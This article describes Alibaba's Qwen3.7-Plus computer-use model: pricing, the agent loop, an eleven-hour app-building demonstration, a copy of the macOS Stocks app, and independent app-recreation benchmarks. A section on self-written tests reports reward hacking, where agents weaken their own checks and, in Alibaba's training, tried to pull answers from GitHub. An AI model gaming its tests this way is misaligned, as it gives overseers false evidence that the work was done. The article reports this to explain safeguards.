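# Qwen3.7-Plus: its demonstrations of operating software and building apps, June 2026

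## What Qwen3.7-Plus is and how an agent operates a screen

Qwen3.7-Plus is a commercial AI model in the large Qwen family of language models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. It takes text, images and video as input and produces text. Alibaba promotes it mainly as the core of computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software, usually from screenshots. The Decoder's *Qwen3.7-Plus is Alibaba's bid...* reported that, for the launch, the Qwen team had the model build a vocabulary app in an eleven-hour run, recreate Apple's Stocks app for the Mac and buy a cloud server through a browser.

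Qwen announced Qwen3.7-Plus on X on Tuesday 2 June 2026. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the Tuesday announcement, and TMTPost's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.7-Plus Multimodal AI Agent Model* (2026) gives the date. The model is a few days older. Alibaba Cloud's product page, *qwen3.7-plus*, lists the name as equivalent to a 26 May snapshot, or frozen version.

### Access, prices and size

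Qwen3.7-Plus has a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of material the model can take into account at once, and tokens are the pieces into which its software splits text and images. A single request can contain up to 991,808 tokens of input, and the answer can be up to 131,072 tokens long. In thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the input limit is 983,616 tokens and the reasoning can take up to 262,144. An agent uses the context window to hold old screenshots and a record of what it has already done.

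Alibaba released no weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so nobody outside the company can run a copy. Customers send requests to Model Studio, Alibaba's model service, which offers the model through Beijing, Singapore, Frankfurt, Virginia, Tokyo and Hong Kong. Outside researchers can test how the model behaves but cannot examine its internals. To repeat a test later, they can request the May snapshot by name, but in Beijing Alibaba Cloud allows only 600 requests a minute to the snapshot, compared with 30,000 to the ordinary model name. Alibaba now usually keeps the weights of its stronger models closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a shift in which Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed but released the weights of two less capable models.

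Qwen3.7-Plus is easy to confuse with Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba announced in May. Max is more expensive and works only with text; the sample configuration in its launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, lists text as the only input. Max cannot look at a screenshot, but it can write code and run commands for many hours. The post describes a 35-hour run in which it sped up a piece of low-level software. Plus adds vision to the text abilities of the same generation, and the demonstrations here concern only Plus. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, both in its current price list.

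That list, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, gives prices in yuan and sets two rates, depending on how much input a request contains. The dollar amounts below are converted at about 7.5 yuan to the dollar.

| Region | Input tokens in the request | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | up to 256,000 | 2 yuan | 8 yuan |
| Beijing | above 256,000 | 6 yuan | 24 yuan |
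| Singapore | up to 256,000 | 2.998 yuan ($0.40) | 11.991 yuan ($1.60) |
| Singapore | above 256,000 | 8.993 yuan ($1.20) | 35.972 yuan ($4.80) |

These are list prices, which Alibaba is temporarily discounting by 20 percent. If a request has more than 256,000 input tokens, the higher rate applies to the whole request, including the first 256,000. At the Singapore list price, excluding output, a request with 256,000 input tokens costs about 10 cents and one with 257,000 costs about 31 cents.

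Press reports disagree on the output price. The Decoder gave $2.40 per million tokens, while CometAPI, a reseller of model access, quotes $1.60 for Alibaba's US-only service, where Alibaba charges the same yuan amounts as in Singapore. Alibaba's price list supports the lower figure. The $2.40 may come from an older product, since Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* of April 2026 shows exactly $0.40 and $2.40 for Qwen3.5-Plus, but a price cut after the launch would also explain the difference. The Decoder calculated that Plus was three times cheaper than Max on output. At current Singapore prices, it is about 4.7 times cheaper on output and a little over six times cheaper on input.

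The model's size is uncertain. The product page gives no count of its parameters (the individual weights), and according to the April model list, Alibaba does not disclose this for its commercial models. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), a later publication from Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, reportedly lists Qwen3.7-Plus in one table as having 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, but marks it only as "closed-source" in others. Active parameters are the ones used to process each token. Because they are a fraction of the total, a very large model needs about as much computation per token as a far smaller one. The same two numbers appear in the name of an earlier Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which the MAI-UI Team used for comparison. The two models may share a design, or someone may have copied the wrong entry.

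### The agent loop

A model that produces only text cannot move a mouse itself, so other software has to show it the screen and carry out the actions it proposes. The repeated cycle of observing the screen, choosing an action, executing it and observing the result is called the agent loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to switch a laptop to dark mode, with the settings window already open.

1. The software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model together with the user's request.
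2. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (the entry "Appearance" is in the left-hand column) and then an action: click at x = 118, y = 304.
3. The surrounding software converts that text into a mouse click at that point on the screen.
4. It takes a second screenshot, which now shows a panel with the options "Light" and "Dark", and sends it to the model with a record of the first step.
5. The model proposes a click on "Dark", and the software executes it.
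6. A third screenshot goes to the model. If the window has turned dark, the model ends the task and marks it a success. If the window is still light, the model proposes something else.

The last step matters because a click that lands a few pixels off the button still counts as executed, and the error shows up only in the next picture. In this kind of loop, the model also evaluates its own work. Qwen-UI-Agent, the system the MAI-UI Team describes, has a `terminate` action that the model uses to close the task and label it a success or a failure. That label can be wrong, so measuring how often an agent succeeds requires a separate check of the computer's actual state.

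The MAI-UI Team writes the model's part of the loop as one formula:

$$(r_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = \pi_\theta(I, o_t, h_t)$$

- $t$ is the number of the current step.
- $I$ is the user's instruction, here "switch to dark mode".
- $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. It can have three parts: the current screenshot, the output of commands, and replies from outside services such as a search engine. A part that the task does not need stays empty, and in the example only the screenshot is present.
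- $h_t$ is the history. For every earlier step $i$ it holds what the model observed, what it reasoned and what it did, that is $o_i$, $r_i$ and $\mathbf{a}_i$, in order. At the first step there is none.
- $r_t$ is the reasoning that the model writes at this step.
- $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the action, or a short sequence of actions, that it proposes.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the rule that turns the three inputs into the two outputs. Here the policy is the model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.

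Researchers call the full record of observations and actions from one attempt a trajectory. The formula comes from Qwen-UI-Agent, a separate, later system that may not share Qwen3.7-Plus's list of actions. But the formula fits any agent that works from screenshots and keeps a history, and Alibaba's description of Qwen3.7-Plus is consistent with it.

The symbol $\mathbf{a}_t$ is bold because it can stand for several actions. To search for a word, an agent could click in the search field, type the word and press Enter as three steps with three screenshots, or the model could output all three actions together. Batching the actions is faster, but typing then begins before a new screenshot can show whether the click reached the field. The MAI-UI Team reports that more than 40 percent of Qwen-UI-Agent's action outputs in computer tasks contain such a batch.

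The history $h_t$ is the expensive part because a model keeps no memory between requests, so each request must include the earlier steps. If, for illustration, every step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains 200,000 tokens of input, and the hundred requests together contain 10.1 million. At $0.40 per million, that is about four dollars for one task. Around step 129, the requests would cross 256,000 tokens and triple in price. Alibaba reduces the cost with caching, a discount on input that the service has recently processed. In the automatic variant, repeated tokens cost a fifth of the normal rate. Developers can also discard old screenshots, at the risk of losing information the agent still needs.

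The developer also chooses how much of the model's earlier reasoning to include in the history. According to The Decoder, Alibaba's `preserve_thinking` setting keeps the reasoning from previous turns, and the Qwen team recommends it for agent tasks. In the formula, this reasoning is $r_1$ to $r_{t-1}$. An agent that can reread why it opened a menu is less likely to open it again, but the text takes up room and costs money like any other input.

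### Clicks, commands and the position of a button

The windows, buttons and menus in the dark-mode example make up a graphical user interface, or GUI. Most computers also have a command line, or CLI, a text interface in which typed commands run programs and change files. On a Linux computer with the common GNOME desktop, one command does the work of both clicks:

`gsettings set org.gnome.desktop.interface color-scheme prefer-dark`

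A second command reads the setting back, so the agent can confirm the stored value without a screenshot. This works well for a language model because the input and output are both text. But many programs and websites are designed for people who look and click, and offer no command for what the user wants. The MAI-UI Team says roughly that the GUI gives access to nearly everything, while commands suit structured work such as processing data or handling files.

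A hybrid agent can use both within one task. Alibaba presents this as the main feature of Qwen3.7-Plus, and Alibaba Cloud describes the model as combining GUI and CLI interactions in a single agent loop. This is particularly useful for building software, because an agent can write and compile a program with commands, then open it and try its buttons as a user would. Some faults, such as a label covering a button, are obvious in a screenshot but never appear in a compiler's output.

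Clicking, unlike issuing a command, requires the model to supply the screen coordinates of the element that an instruction refers to. Researchers call finding that position grounding. It is a separate skill from planning, because a model may correctly plan to press "Dark" next and still give a point in the empty space beside the button. Small icons on large, crowded screens make grounding harder, and so does resizing the image. If the surrounding software halves a screenshot's width and height before sending it, the model's coordinates refer to the smaller image, and the software has to double them before it clicks. To an observer, a mistake in that conversion looks the same as a mistake by the model.

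### The software around the model

That surrounding software is usually called the harness. It supplies the model's observations, tools, memory and instructions, and it executes the actions. A model on its own receives input and returns text, without changing anything on a computer. Qwen3.7-Plus runs in Alibaba's data centres, while the harness and the screen may be on a customer's laptop.

Qwen3.7-Plus works with several existing harnesses, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, OpenClaw and Alibaba's own Qwen Code, according to The Decoder. Alibaba claims stable performance across all of them, The Standard reported. The launch post for Qwen3.7-Max gives some idea of how the company pursues this. Its engineers split each training exercise into a task, a harness and a verifier, which checks the result, and then recombine them so that the model meets the same task under different harnesses.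 This is meant to keep it from learning tricks that work in only one. The post reports consistent results for Max on two benchmarks, one of them internal to Alibaba, but neither result measures Plus.

Harnesses differ in ways that affect whether a task succeeds. A harness may send a new screenshot after every click or only after a batch of clicks, provide a command line or only a mouse, and stop the agent after fifty steps or let it continue for hours. An agent's failure may therefore come from the model or the harness, and its success depends on both.

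A user can also keep control through the harness. Qwen-UI-Agent has an `ask_user` action, which the MAI-UI Team intends for requesting missing information and for getting confirmation before making payments or handling sensitive data. This safeguard works only if the model chooses the action at the right moment. A developer can add a stronger safeguard by programming the harness to block any click on a payment button until the user approves it.

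## The vocabulary app built in an eleven-hour run

To show how Qwen3.7-Plus handles a whole software project, Alibaba's Qwen team had a hybrid agent build an app for learning English vocabulary. According to the team's account, reported by The Decoder, the agent worked for more than eleven hours, called the model more than 1,000 times and produced more than 10,000 lines of code. It also wrote the requirements, installed the app, tested it on screen and managed its versions.

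### From requirements to new versions

The Decoder's list of stages ends with version management. A developer article from Alibaba Cloud, which circulates in condensed form, adds documentation updates and app upgrades. Neither account describes the app's features, so the walkthrough below uses an invented one, in which the app repeats a word the day after the learner gets it wrong.

1. Requirements: the agent writes the rule into a specification. It has to settle what the request left open, for instance whether "the next day" begins at midnight or 24 hours after the mistake.
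2. Code: it writes a function that stores the date of each wrong answer and a screen that shows the cards due today.
3. Installation: it compiles the program and installs it on the test machine. Missing libraries and permissions usually come to light here.
4. Test cases: it writes down checks, such as answering "borrow" wrongly, moving the clock forward a day and confirming that "borrow" is back.
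5. Testing through the GUI: it opens the app and carries out those checks with clicks and typing, as a learner would.
6. Parallel scenarios: it tries several situations side by side, perhaps a new learner with no saved words and a returning one with 200 overdue cards.
7. Documentation: it revises the specification and instructions to match what the program now does.
8. New versions: it saves the changes as a numbered version, so that it can return to the previous one if an upgrade breaks something.

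The stages probably repeated, since every new version needs another installation and another round of tests.

### What the screen adds to a test

A compiler misses layout faults because it checks only the code's grammar. An ordinary automated test, which runs a piece of the program and compares the result with an expected value, can miss them too.

Suppose the vocabulary app shows one word per card, with its definition and a "Next" button underneath. The verb "run" has dozens of meanings, so in a small window its definition pushes the button below the bottom edge, and a learner who reaches that card can't move on. The program still compiles, and a test that calls the function behind the button passes because the function works. An agent that tests through the GUI takes a screenshot and finds no "Next" button to click. It can then make the definition scroll, reinstall the app and look again.

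In its August release post for a later Qwen model, Alibaba gave its own examples of faults, including an upside-down television in a 3D scene and a misaligned interface. According to the post, the later model can spot and correct such faults in its own work. The post is cited here from a translated copy on the website of Tabbit, a browser maker (*Qwen3.8 Max*, 2026).

Checking an app through screenshots can miss faults. A screenshot shows only the state the agent opened, so an app that loses the learner's progress on restarting looks normal until someone restarts it. A card that teaches the wrong meaning of a word also looks normal. Even when a fault is visible in the screenshot, the model can overlook it.

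### Forty seconds and ten lines per call

Eleven hours, 1,000 calls and 10,000 lines average out to about 40 seconds and ten lines per call. These averages are rough because Alibaba gives all three figures as "more than".

*Qwen 3.7 Plus* (2026), a review by the marketing agency Digital Applied, cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the model took about 2.3 seconds to begin an answer and then produced about 53 tokens a second. At that speed it could write roughly 2,000 tokens in the 40 seconds available for each call, if calls ran one after another and nothing else took any time. Compiling, installing and waiting for windows to open also take time, so the true average was probably lower, unless the parallel test scenarios involved simultaneous calls. Ten lines of ordinary code come to perhaps 100 or 150 tokens. If the model wrote close to 2,000 tokens per call,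 most of its output was reasoning, commands, clicks, documents and code that it later replaced.

Neither The Decoder nor Alibaba Cloud's article gives a token count or a bill. Assuming 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per call, the cost at the lower price band would be

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{50{,}000 \times \$0.40 + 2{,}000 \times \$1.60}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$20.00 + \$3.20 = \$23.20$$

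The estimated cost depends mostly on how much history the agent sent with each call. If 90% of the input qualified for the automatic cache discount, the total would fall to about $9. If the agent sent 300,000 tokens with each call, every call would be in the higher price band and the run would cost about $370. These amounts cover only the model fees for one run, not earlier failures, the test machine or the engineers who prepared the harness.

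If each call added around 2,000 tokens, the history would have filled the million-token context window about halfway through the run. The harness would then have had to drop or summarise old material, or split the work into separate sessions. In either case, the requirements document would have been useful during the run, because the agent could reread it after the original discussion was no longer in context.

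### The case for the demonstration

The most impressive thing about the run is how long the project stayed coherent. A developer can see at once whether a single function works, but in an eleven-hour project, a bad decision about how to store the words may not cause trouble until hours later, when the agent adds a search screen and much of the other code already depends on that decision.

A simple model shows how demanding this is. Let $p$ be the probability that any one call introduces a mistake which the agent never repairs, and suppose that such mistakes are independent. The probability that $n$ calls contain none is

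$$P = (1-p)^n$$

With 1,000 calls and an average of one fatal mistake per thousand, $P$ is about 37 percent. With one per hundred, it is about 0.004 percent. An agent that delivers a working app after 1,000 calls has therefore either made very few serious mistakes or caught most of them in time. WinBuzzer's *Alibaba Pitches Qwen3.7-Plus as Computer-Use AI Agent* also notes that small mistakes compound over long chains of actions and that a long-running agent has to be able to recover. It still counts reliability among the things Alibaba has yet to prove.

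Without the number of attempts, the vocabulary app is weak evidence of whether the agent nearly always finishes such projects or usually fails. If $p$ is 0.3 percent, a run of 1,000 calls succeeds only about one time in twenty, but a team that tried twenty times would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

### What an outsider can check

Nobody outside Alibaba can settle that question from the published accounts. The Decoder, WinBuzzer and the condensed Alibaba Cloud article report no starting prompt, source code, trajectory, number of attempts, log of human interventions, or test of the app by anyone outside the company. Alibaba may have released some of this material elsewhere.

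The starting prompt would show how much of the design came from the agent. A prompt like "Build an app for learning English words" would leave it nearly every decision, while a twenty-page brief with sketches of each screen would leave it mostly the coding. An account of the run could describe either case as building an app from scratch.

With the code, other people could install the app, see what the 10,000 lines contain, and check for large pieces copied from existing projects. The trajectory would show whether the agent made steady progress over the eleven hours or spent half of them on one installation error. Only the trajectory can show whether the on-screen tests found any faults and whether the agent fixed them, which is the main thing the demonstration is supposed to illustrate.

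Alibaba Cloud's article describes the agent as working autonomously and continuously. An engineer could still have restarted a frozen program, approved a download or chosen which of several versions to present. These are small interventions, but a customer who leaves the agent alone overnight wouldn't have them.

The lack of an outside test matters most to people who want to use the app. Neither The Decoder nor Alibaba Cloud says how many test cases the agent wrote or what share passed, although Alibaba does report ten test cases for the copy of the Stocks app. The Qwen team reports that the run produced an app, but there is not enough evidence to conclude that a learner could use it for a month without losing data.

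### Lines of code as a measure

The 10,000-line figure is the least informative because it measures only the volume of code. If a vocabulary app stored 5,000 words in a source file, one per line, half of those 10,000 lines would be a word list. An agent that copies the same layout into thirty screens also writes far more lines than one that defines the layout once and reuses it, and the longer program is worse because every later correction to the layout has to be made in thirty places. It is also unclear whether Alibaba counted only the finished program or everything the agent wrote, including discarded drafts.

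Difficulty is also hard to judge from the number of lines. In another project in the release post that Tabbit reproduces, the later model Qwen3.8-Max was given a research paper on choosing training data for language models and had to repeat the paper's experiments without starter code. It wrote about 7,600 lines in about 125 hours, which is less code than the vocabulary app in a run more than eleven times as long. Some of that time went into training runs on graphics chips. The post reports that the model reproduced the paper's six main conclusions and then found a method that scored 2.7 points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems.

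Software often improves when parts are removed, and so did the circuit Qwen3.8-Max built in a chip-design task from the same post. Its first working version had 8,298 gates, the elementary switches of digital logic, and its final one had 678.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the vocabulary run, the agent wrote the requirements, the program and the test cases. Such tests are useful for finding places where the program fails to do what the agent intended, but much less useful for finding the agent's misunderstandings, because the same misunderstanding can shape both the program and the tests.

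For the invented feature, suppose the user meant that a missed word should return the next morning, but the agent built in a 24-hour delay. It writes a test that moves the clock forward by 24 hours, and the test passes. A learner who misses "borrow" at nine in the evening and opens the app at eight the next morning does not see the word, yet no test fails.

An agent that controls its own tests can pass a failed check by making the check easier instead of repairing the program. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a good score without doing the intended work. There is no evidence that this happened in the vocabulary run, but Alibaba has encountered it elsewhere. In its post on Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba Cloud says it used that model to monitor training on software tasks. Over more than 80 hours, the system flagged 1,618 cases of hacking, out of an unstated total. Some involved attempts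 to get the correct answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Alibaba guards against this in its own benchmarks. For NL2Repo, which asks an agent to write a whole code repository from a description, it disabled commands that could download the finished repository. The results that Tabbit reproduces list an NL2Repo score of 47.2 for Qwen3.7-Max but none for Qwen3.7-Plus.

Plus was tested on RecreationBench, an internal Alibaba benchmark that is closer to the vocabulary project. An agent has to rebuild a whole existing application after operating it, without seeing its source code or using the internet. The tasks cover Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. The rebuilt application is judged against the original, so the agent cannot make the task easier by rewriting the requirements. Plus scored 30.2, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16.2 but well behind Qwen3.8-Max at 51.7 and Anthropic's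 Claude Fable 5 at 56.1. On Vision2Web, where agents build web pages and whole websites and another AI model grades the results, Plus scored 42.1, compared with 69.0 for Qwen3.8-Max and 70.5 for Fable 5.

These results are consistent with the vocabulary run, because an agent that sets its own requirements can choose goals within its reach, while one that copies an existing application has to reproduce the difficult parts too. They do suggest that Plus had considerable room to improve at building software to someone else's standard. Alibaba produced all of the scores and also designed RecreationBench. By August it was promoting a newer model and had less reason to present Plus at its best, so the gap between the two Qwen models deserves some caution.

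### Longer runs with more to check

Several of Alibaba's other long runs give an outsider more to work with.

| Project | Model | Length | Recorded activity | Basis for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary app | Qwen3.7-Plus | over 11 hours | over 1,000 model calls | the agent's own tests |
| Attention kernel | Qwen3.7-Max | about 35 hours | 1,158 tool calls, 432 evaluations | speed, measured by a ready-made script |
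| Research paper | Qwen3.8-Max | about 125 hours | over 1,100 operations, 33 training rounds | the paper's published conclusions |
| oh-my-cli | Qwen3.8-Max | about 16 days | 265 commits, 127 pull requests, 151 issues | a public repository |

A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a graphics or AI chip. The one in Qwen3.7-Max's 35-hour run computes attention, which a language model uses to relate new tokens to earlier ones. Alibaba's engineers gave the model a task description, an existing version of the kernel and a script that evaluated each attempt. The chip was made by T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor unit. According to Alibaba Cloud, the chip was not in the model's training data and the model had no documentation for it.

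The final kernel was 10 times as fast as the existing version, as a geometric mean over several workloads. For $n$ workloads with speedups $s_1$ to $s_n$, the geometric mean is

$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

so speedups of 5 and 20 average out at 10. A target like this makes the length of the run meaningful. Alibaba reports that the model was still finding improvements after 30 hours, and the script could confirm each one. For the vocabulary app, nobody can tell whether the eleventh hour made the program any better.

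Alibaba also gave the kernel task to other models under the same conditions. GLM 5.1 reached 7.3 times the original speed, Kimi K2.6 5.0, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3 and the older Qwen3.6-Plus 1.1. The existing kernel may have suited the T-Head chip badly, which would make a large speedup easier to achieve than it sounds, but the comparison is still useful because every model started from that kernel. Part of the difference came from how long the models kept working, since a session ended after five rounds in a row without a tool call, and some models stopped early this way. Alibaba gives only one result per model, so luck may also explain some of the difference, and a text-only model's kernel result does not show that Plus can develop an app.

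The oh-my-cli project is more like the vocabulary app. Alibaba asked Qwen3.8-Max to build a harness for coding agents from scratch and keep improving it. New requirements went into GitHub as issues, which are written tasks or fault reports. The agent claimed an issue, wrote the code and ran the tests. If they passed, it merged the change into the main program. In its launch announcement, Alibaba (2026) confirms that the project lasted 16 days and states that the software is open source, so outsiders can examine it.

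Anyone can therefore install oh-my-cli, read its code and follow the order of the changes. A sceptic can also write new tests for it, which is impossible for an app that exists only in a launch demonstration. The project had 265 commits, or saved changes, in 16 days, about 17 a day. But like a line count, these activity figures don't measure the value of the work, since a commit may fix a serious fault or a spelling mistake. The agent also took requirements from user and developer feedback, so people helped decide what it built, even if none of them wrote the code.

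Qwen3.8-Max is much stronger than Plus by Alibaba's own scores, so the repository cannot substitute for the vocabulary app's missing code. It does show that Alibaba can make a long agent project available for inspection.

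## Copying the macOS Stocks app and writing code from images

In another demonstration, the Qwen team had Qwen3.7-Plus copy Stocks, the app included with macOS that shows share prices and charts. The Decoder reports that the agent operated the original, worked out the structure of its interface, wrote a copy and tested it. The copy should be easier to judge than the vocabulary app, whose functions the agent was free to choose, because anyone with a Mac can check what the original does. But neither The Decoder nor Alibaba Cloud's condensed article provides the copy.

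### From Apple's window to a running copy

The agent began by clicking through the original app and recording its layout. The Decoder does not say whether the agent worked from screenshots alone. On a Mac, a program with the right permission can also read another program's accessibility tree, the list of buttons, text fields and labels that macOS passes to screen readers for blind users. An agent can use the tree to identify a search field without recognising it in an image, but it still needs screenshots to see colours, spacing and the look of a chart.

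Next it wrote code in SwiftUI, Apple's framework for building interfaces. A programmer describes what a window should contain, and SwiftUI draws it and updates it when the data change. For an app like Stocks, the description might be a list of companies on the left and the selected company's price and chart on the right. A screenshot shows much of that structure.

Prices copied from the screenshot would be out of date within seconds, so the agent connected its app to an outside market-data service. When a user picks a company, such an app typically sends the company's ticker symbol to the service, receives prices as structured text and plots them. Apple's window doesn't show how to do this, so the agent needs the service's documentation, or knowledge of it from training. It usually also needs an access key that a person has to provide.

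Finally, the agent compiled and launched the app and ran ten functional tests.

### The ten tests

The copy passed all ten, according to Alibaba Cloud's condensed article, which names these functions:

- loading prices
- switching between stocks
- viewing several time periods
- searching and filtering
- opening panels with details

The list ends in "etc.", so the remaining tests are unknown. The named tests cover most everyday uses of Stocks, but the agent ran them itself, as it did with the vocabulary app.

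Ten tests is also a small number. Suppose the ten tests were a random sample of the actions a user might take in the copy, and a share $q$ of those actions fails. The probability that all ten tests pass is $(1-q)^{10}$, which is about 35 percent if one action in ten fails and about 6 percent if one in four fails. The real tests were probably easier than a random sample, because an agent tends to test the features it built rather than those it left out.

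It also matters how strict each test was. A test of the time periods could pass if clicking "1M" changes the chart, while a stricter one would compare the plotted prices with those in Apple's app.

### What an agent can learn from the screen

A copied app can match the original in appearance, visible behaviour or hidden logic. Operating the original reveals some of these much more fully than others.

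| Part of the app | Example in a share-price app | What operating the original reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | colours, spacing, position of the chart | nearly everything in the windows the agent opens |
| Visible behaviour | the chart changes when the user picks another company | whatever the agent's own clicks and typing set off |
| Hidden logic | stored data, handling of errors, labels for screen readers | indirect signs, if the agent creates the right situation |

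Even a single number on the screen can depend on a rule the screen does not show. Suppose a share closed yesterday at $200, opened this morning at $204 and now trades at $206. It has risen 3 percent from yesterday's close and about 1 percent from this morning's opening price. A copy that uses the wrong starting price looks just like the original and passes any test that only checks whether a percentage appears. To find the rule, the agent has to compare several prices with the percentages beside them.

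Other rules rarely come up. When a company splits each share into four, the price drops from, say, $400 to $100 without costing shareholders anything. An app that does not adjust the older prices will show the split as a 75 percent crash. The agent would see this only if it happened to open such a company and choose a period long enough to include the split.

An agent can uncover some hidden logic by experiment, such as disconnecting the network to see the error message, or quitting the app and reopening it to see whether the list of companies survived. It still won't learn how the original stores that list or what happens if the file is damaged. A copy can also look identical in screenshots while its buttons have no accessibility labels, so a blind user hears only "button". An agent that reads the accessibility tree can check for this. None of the functions Alibaba Cloud names concerns storage,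 errors or accessibility.

### Whether the model already knew the app

The web has many screenshots of Stocks, user guides to it and hobby projects that imitate it. The model is unlikely to have memorised the app's source code, which Apple keeps closed. But if the other material was in its training data, the model could fill in a screen that the agent never opened. That would help someone who just wants a copy, but it would make it hard for a researcher to tell whether the agent can learn an app by using it.

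Familiarity can also cause mistakes. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) studies visual pattern-completion bias, in which a model writing code from a screenshot continues a pattern it expects, even where the image departs from it. If nine companies in a list have a green badge and the tenth has a grey one, the model might write code that gives all ten a green badge.

An unfamiliar app would give a cleaner test. Researchers could write one with rules that nobody could guess, keep it off the internet and ask the agent to copy it. It would be easier to alter a familiar app, for instance by showing rising prices in red and falling prices in green, as Chinese market screens do. If the agent's copy shows rises in green, the agent relied on its memory instead of the app. Researchers could also give the agent only the words "the macOS Stocks app" and no access to the program. Whatever it got right would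 have come from training, and the improvement with access would measure what it learned by looking.

### Independent tests of app recreation

Researchers outside Alibaba have tested this kind of copying, though not with Qwen3.7-Plus. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build working replicas of 28 websites and 26 Android apps, including Reddit, Notion and the media player VLC. The agents see screenshots of the original and act by pointing and typing. They get no list of features and no access to the code or an accessibility tree.

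The researchers score each replica against a hidden checklist, with 1,446 requirements across the 54 apps. A typical requirement is to create an object and confirm that it also appears in another view. An AI model drafted the checklists from screenshots that a person had recorded, and a second person checked them against the live app. GPT-6 Astra then operates the replica and grades each requirement as full (1 point), partial (0.5), placeholder (0.25) or broken (0). If $F$, $P$ and $L$ are the shares of requirements graded full, partial and placeholder, the score is

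$$S = F + 0.5P + 0.25L$$

For the best system, this gives 0.229 + 0.5 × 0.522 + 0.25 × 0.159 = 0.530. Each of the five systems attempted each of 42 apps once.

| Model and harness | Score | Fully reproduced | Evidence that the agent reached the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 0.530 | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 0.472 | 18.9% | 35.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, ZCode | 0.362 | 13.5% | 25.9% |
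| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 0.352 | 13.4% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 0.277 | 5.2% | 18.7% |

An AI judge estimated the last column from a sample of exploration screenshots. The estimates suggest that the agents stopped exploring long before they had seen everything. They also did a poor job of building what they had seen. Where there was evidence that Kimi K3 had reached a feature, its replica earned an average of 0.60 for that feature. On the websites, browsing and navigation earned the most credit (0.487), and automation and recurring tasks earned the least (0.058), although only two sites had requirements of the last type.

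Some of these apps are as well known as Stocks, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on them. Even so, the best system fully reproduced fewer than one in four requirements. The exact scores are less certain than this general result. Four experts agreed with more than 95 percent of the judge's decisions, but they reviewed only 20 samples, and with a single attempt per app, luck could have affected the scores.

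The benchmark does not score layout or styling. It also excludes real-time data because one machine cannot reproduce it faithfully, so the live prices in the Stocks copy would not count.

### Alibaba's lower score for Plus

Plus scored 30.2 on Alibaba's RecreationBench in the company's August results. The later *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 9.15 percent for Plus, the lowest among ten models. GPT-6 Astra leads with 58.1 percent, while Claude Opus 5 has 44.2 percent and Qwen3.8-Max has 34.8 percent.

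The September version has 250 tasks, 50 on each of the benchmark's five platforms, and an agent may spend up to 20 hours on each task. Half of the score comes from programmatic tests, which mostly read exact text and the state of buttons and menus through each system's accessibility or automation interface. The other half comes from an AI judge, which decides whether written statements about screenshots are true. Every test must first pass on the original app, and a human reviewer then checks it. The judge is Qwen3.7-Plus, which gave its own copies a visual score of 9.12 percent, almost the same as their programmatic score of 9.18 percent.

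Qwen3.8-Max's score also fell from August, but by about a third, compared with more than two thirds for Plus. Alibaba may have changed the tasks, the scoring or the harness. The later figure deserves more weight because its detailed method is public and Alibaba had little reason to make its own model look weak.

The perfect score on Stocks is consistent with the 9 percent average on this benchmark. The Stocks agent faced only ten checks, on one famous app. The benchmark gives zero to any copy that fails to build or launch, so the average may include some decent copies among many that never started, though none of Plus's copies passed 90 percent of the programmatic tests. The benchmark also leaves out apps whose main function needs a login or a remote service, so it would exclude Stocks.

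Plus can apparently learn some of the habits it lacks. Bai and colleagues trained it on 35,000 high-scoring recreation attempts by Qwen3.8-Max, 7,000 from each platform. By the end of training, Plus scored higher on five other benchmarks of coding and computer use than it had at its first measured checkpoint, and it looked at its own output more often.

### Typical faults in the copies

Bai and colleagues closely examined the work of four higher-scoring models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. All four reproduced an interface's contents better than its behavior. On the desktop systems and Android, the weakest category of tests always involved buttons, computation or interaction, and its pass rate was 9 to 34 percentage points lower than the pass rate for the interface's structure.

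In a copy of PhotoCollage, an Ubuntu program for arranging pictures, choosing Undo after rotating a photo restored the arrangement but left the photo rotated. This fault wasn't visible on the opening screen. The gap between appearance and function was even clearer in a copy of an Android battery app, which scored 100 percent on the visual tests and 55 percent on the programmatic ones.

Some of these faults probably survive because agents stop checking too soon. Depending on the model, agents relaunched the copy and looked at it after their last code change in only 24 to 48 percent of attempts. In the battery app, the agent noticed a missing cycle count and a broken row, edited the code and never opened the new version. Agents also typed two different values into the same field of the original in only 13 to 17 percent of attempts, although this is the simplest way to discover a rule such as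 how a percentage change is calculated.

The copies were also far smaller than the originals. On the desktop systems and Android, the median copy had about 17 percent as many lines of code. More code did not lead to a better score. GPT-6 Astra had the best result and the smallest median program on four of the five platforms.

Researchers who need reliable copies of apps still correct AI-generated ones by hand. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test for phone agents, uses simulated versions of apps such as WeChat. Its developers gave coding agents specifications, page structures and screenshots, then inspected and fixed the resulting apps.

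### Drawings and web pages from pictures

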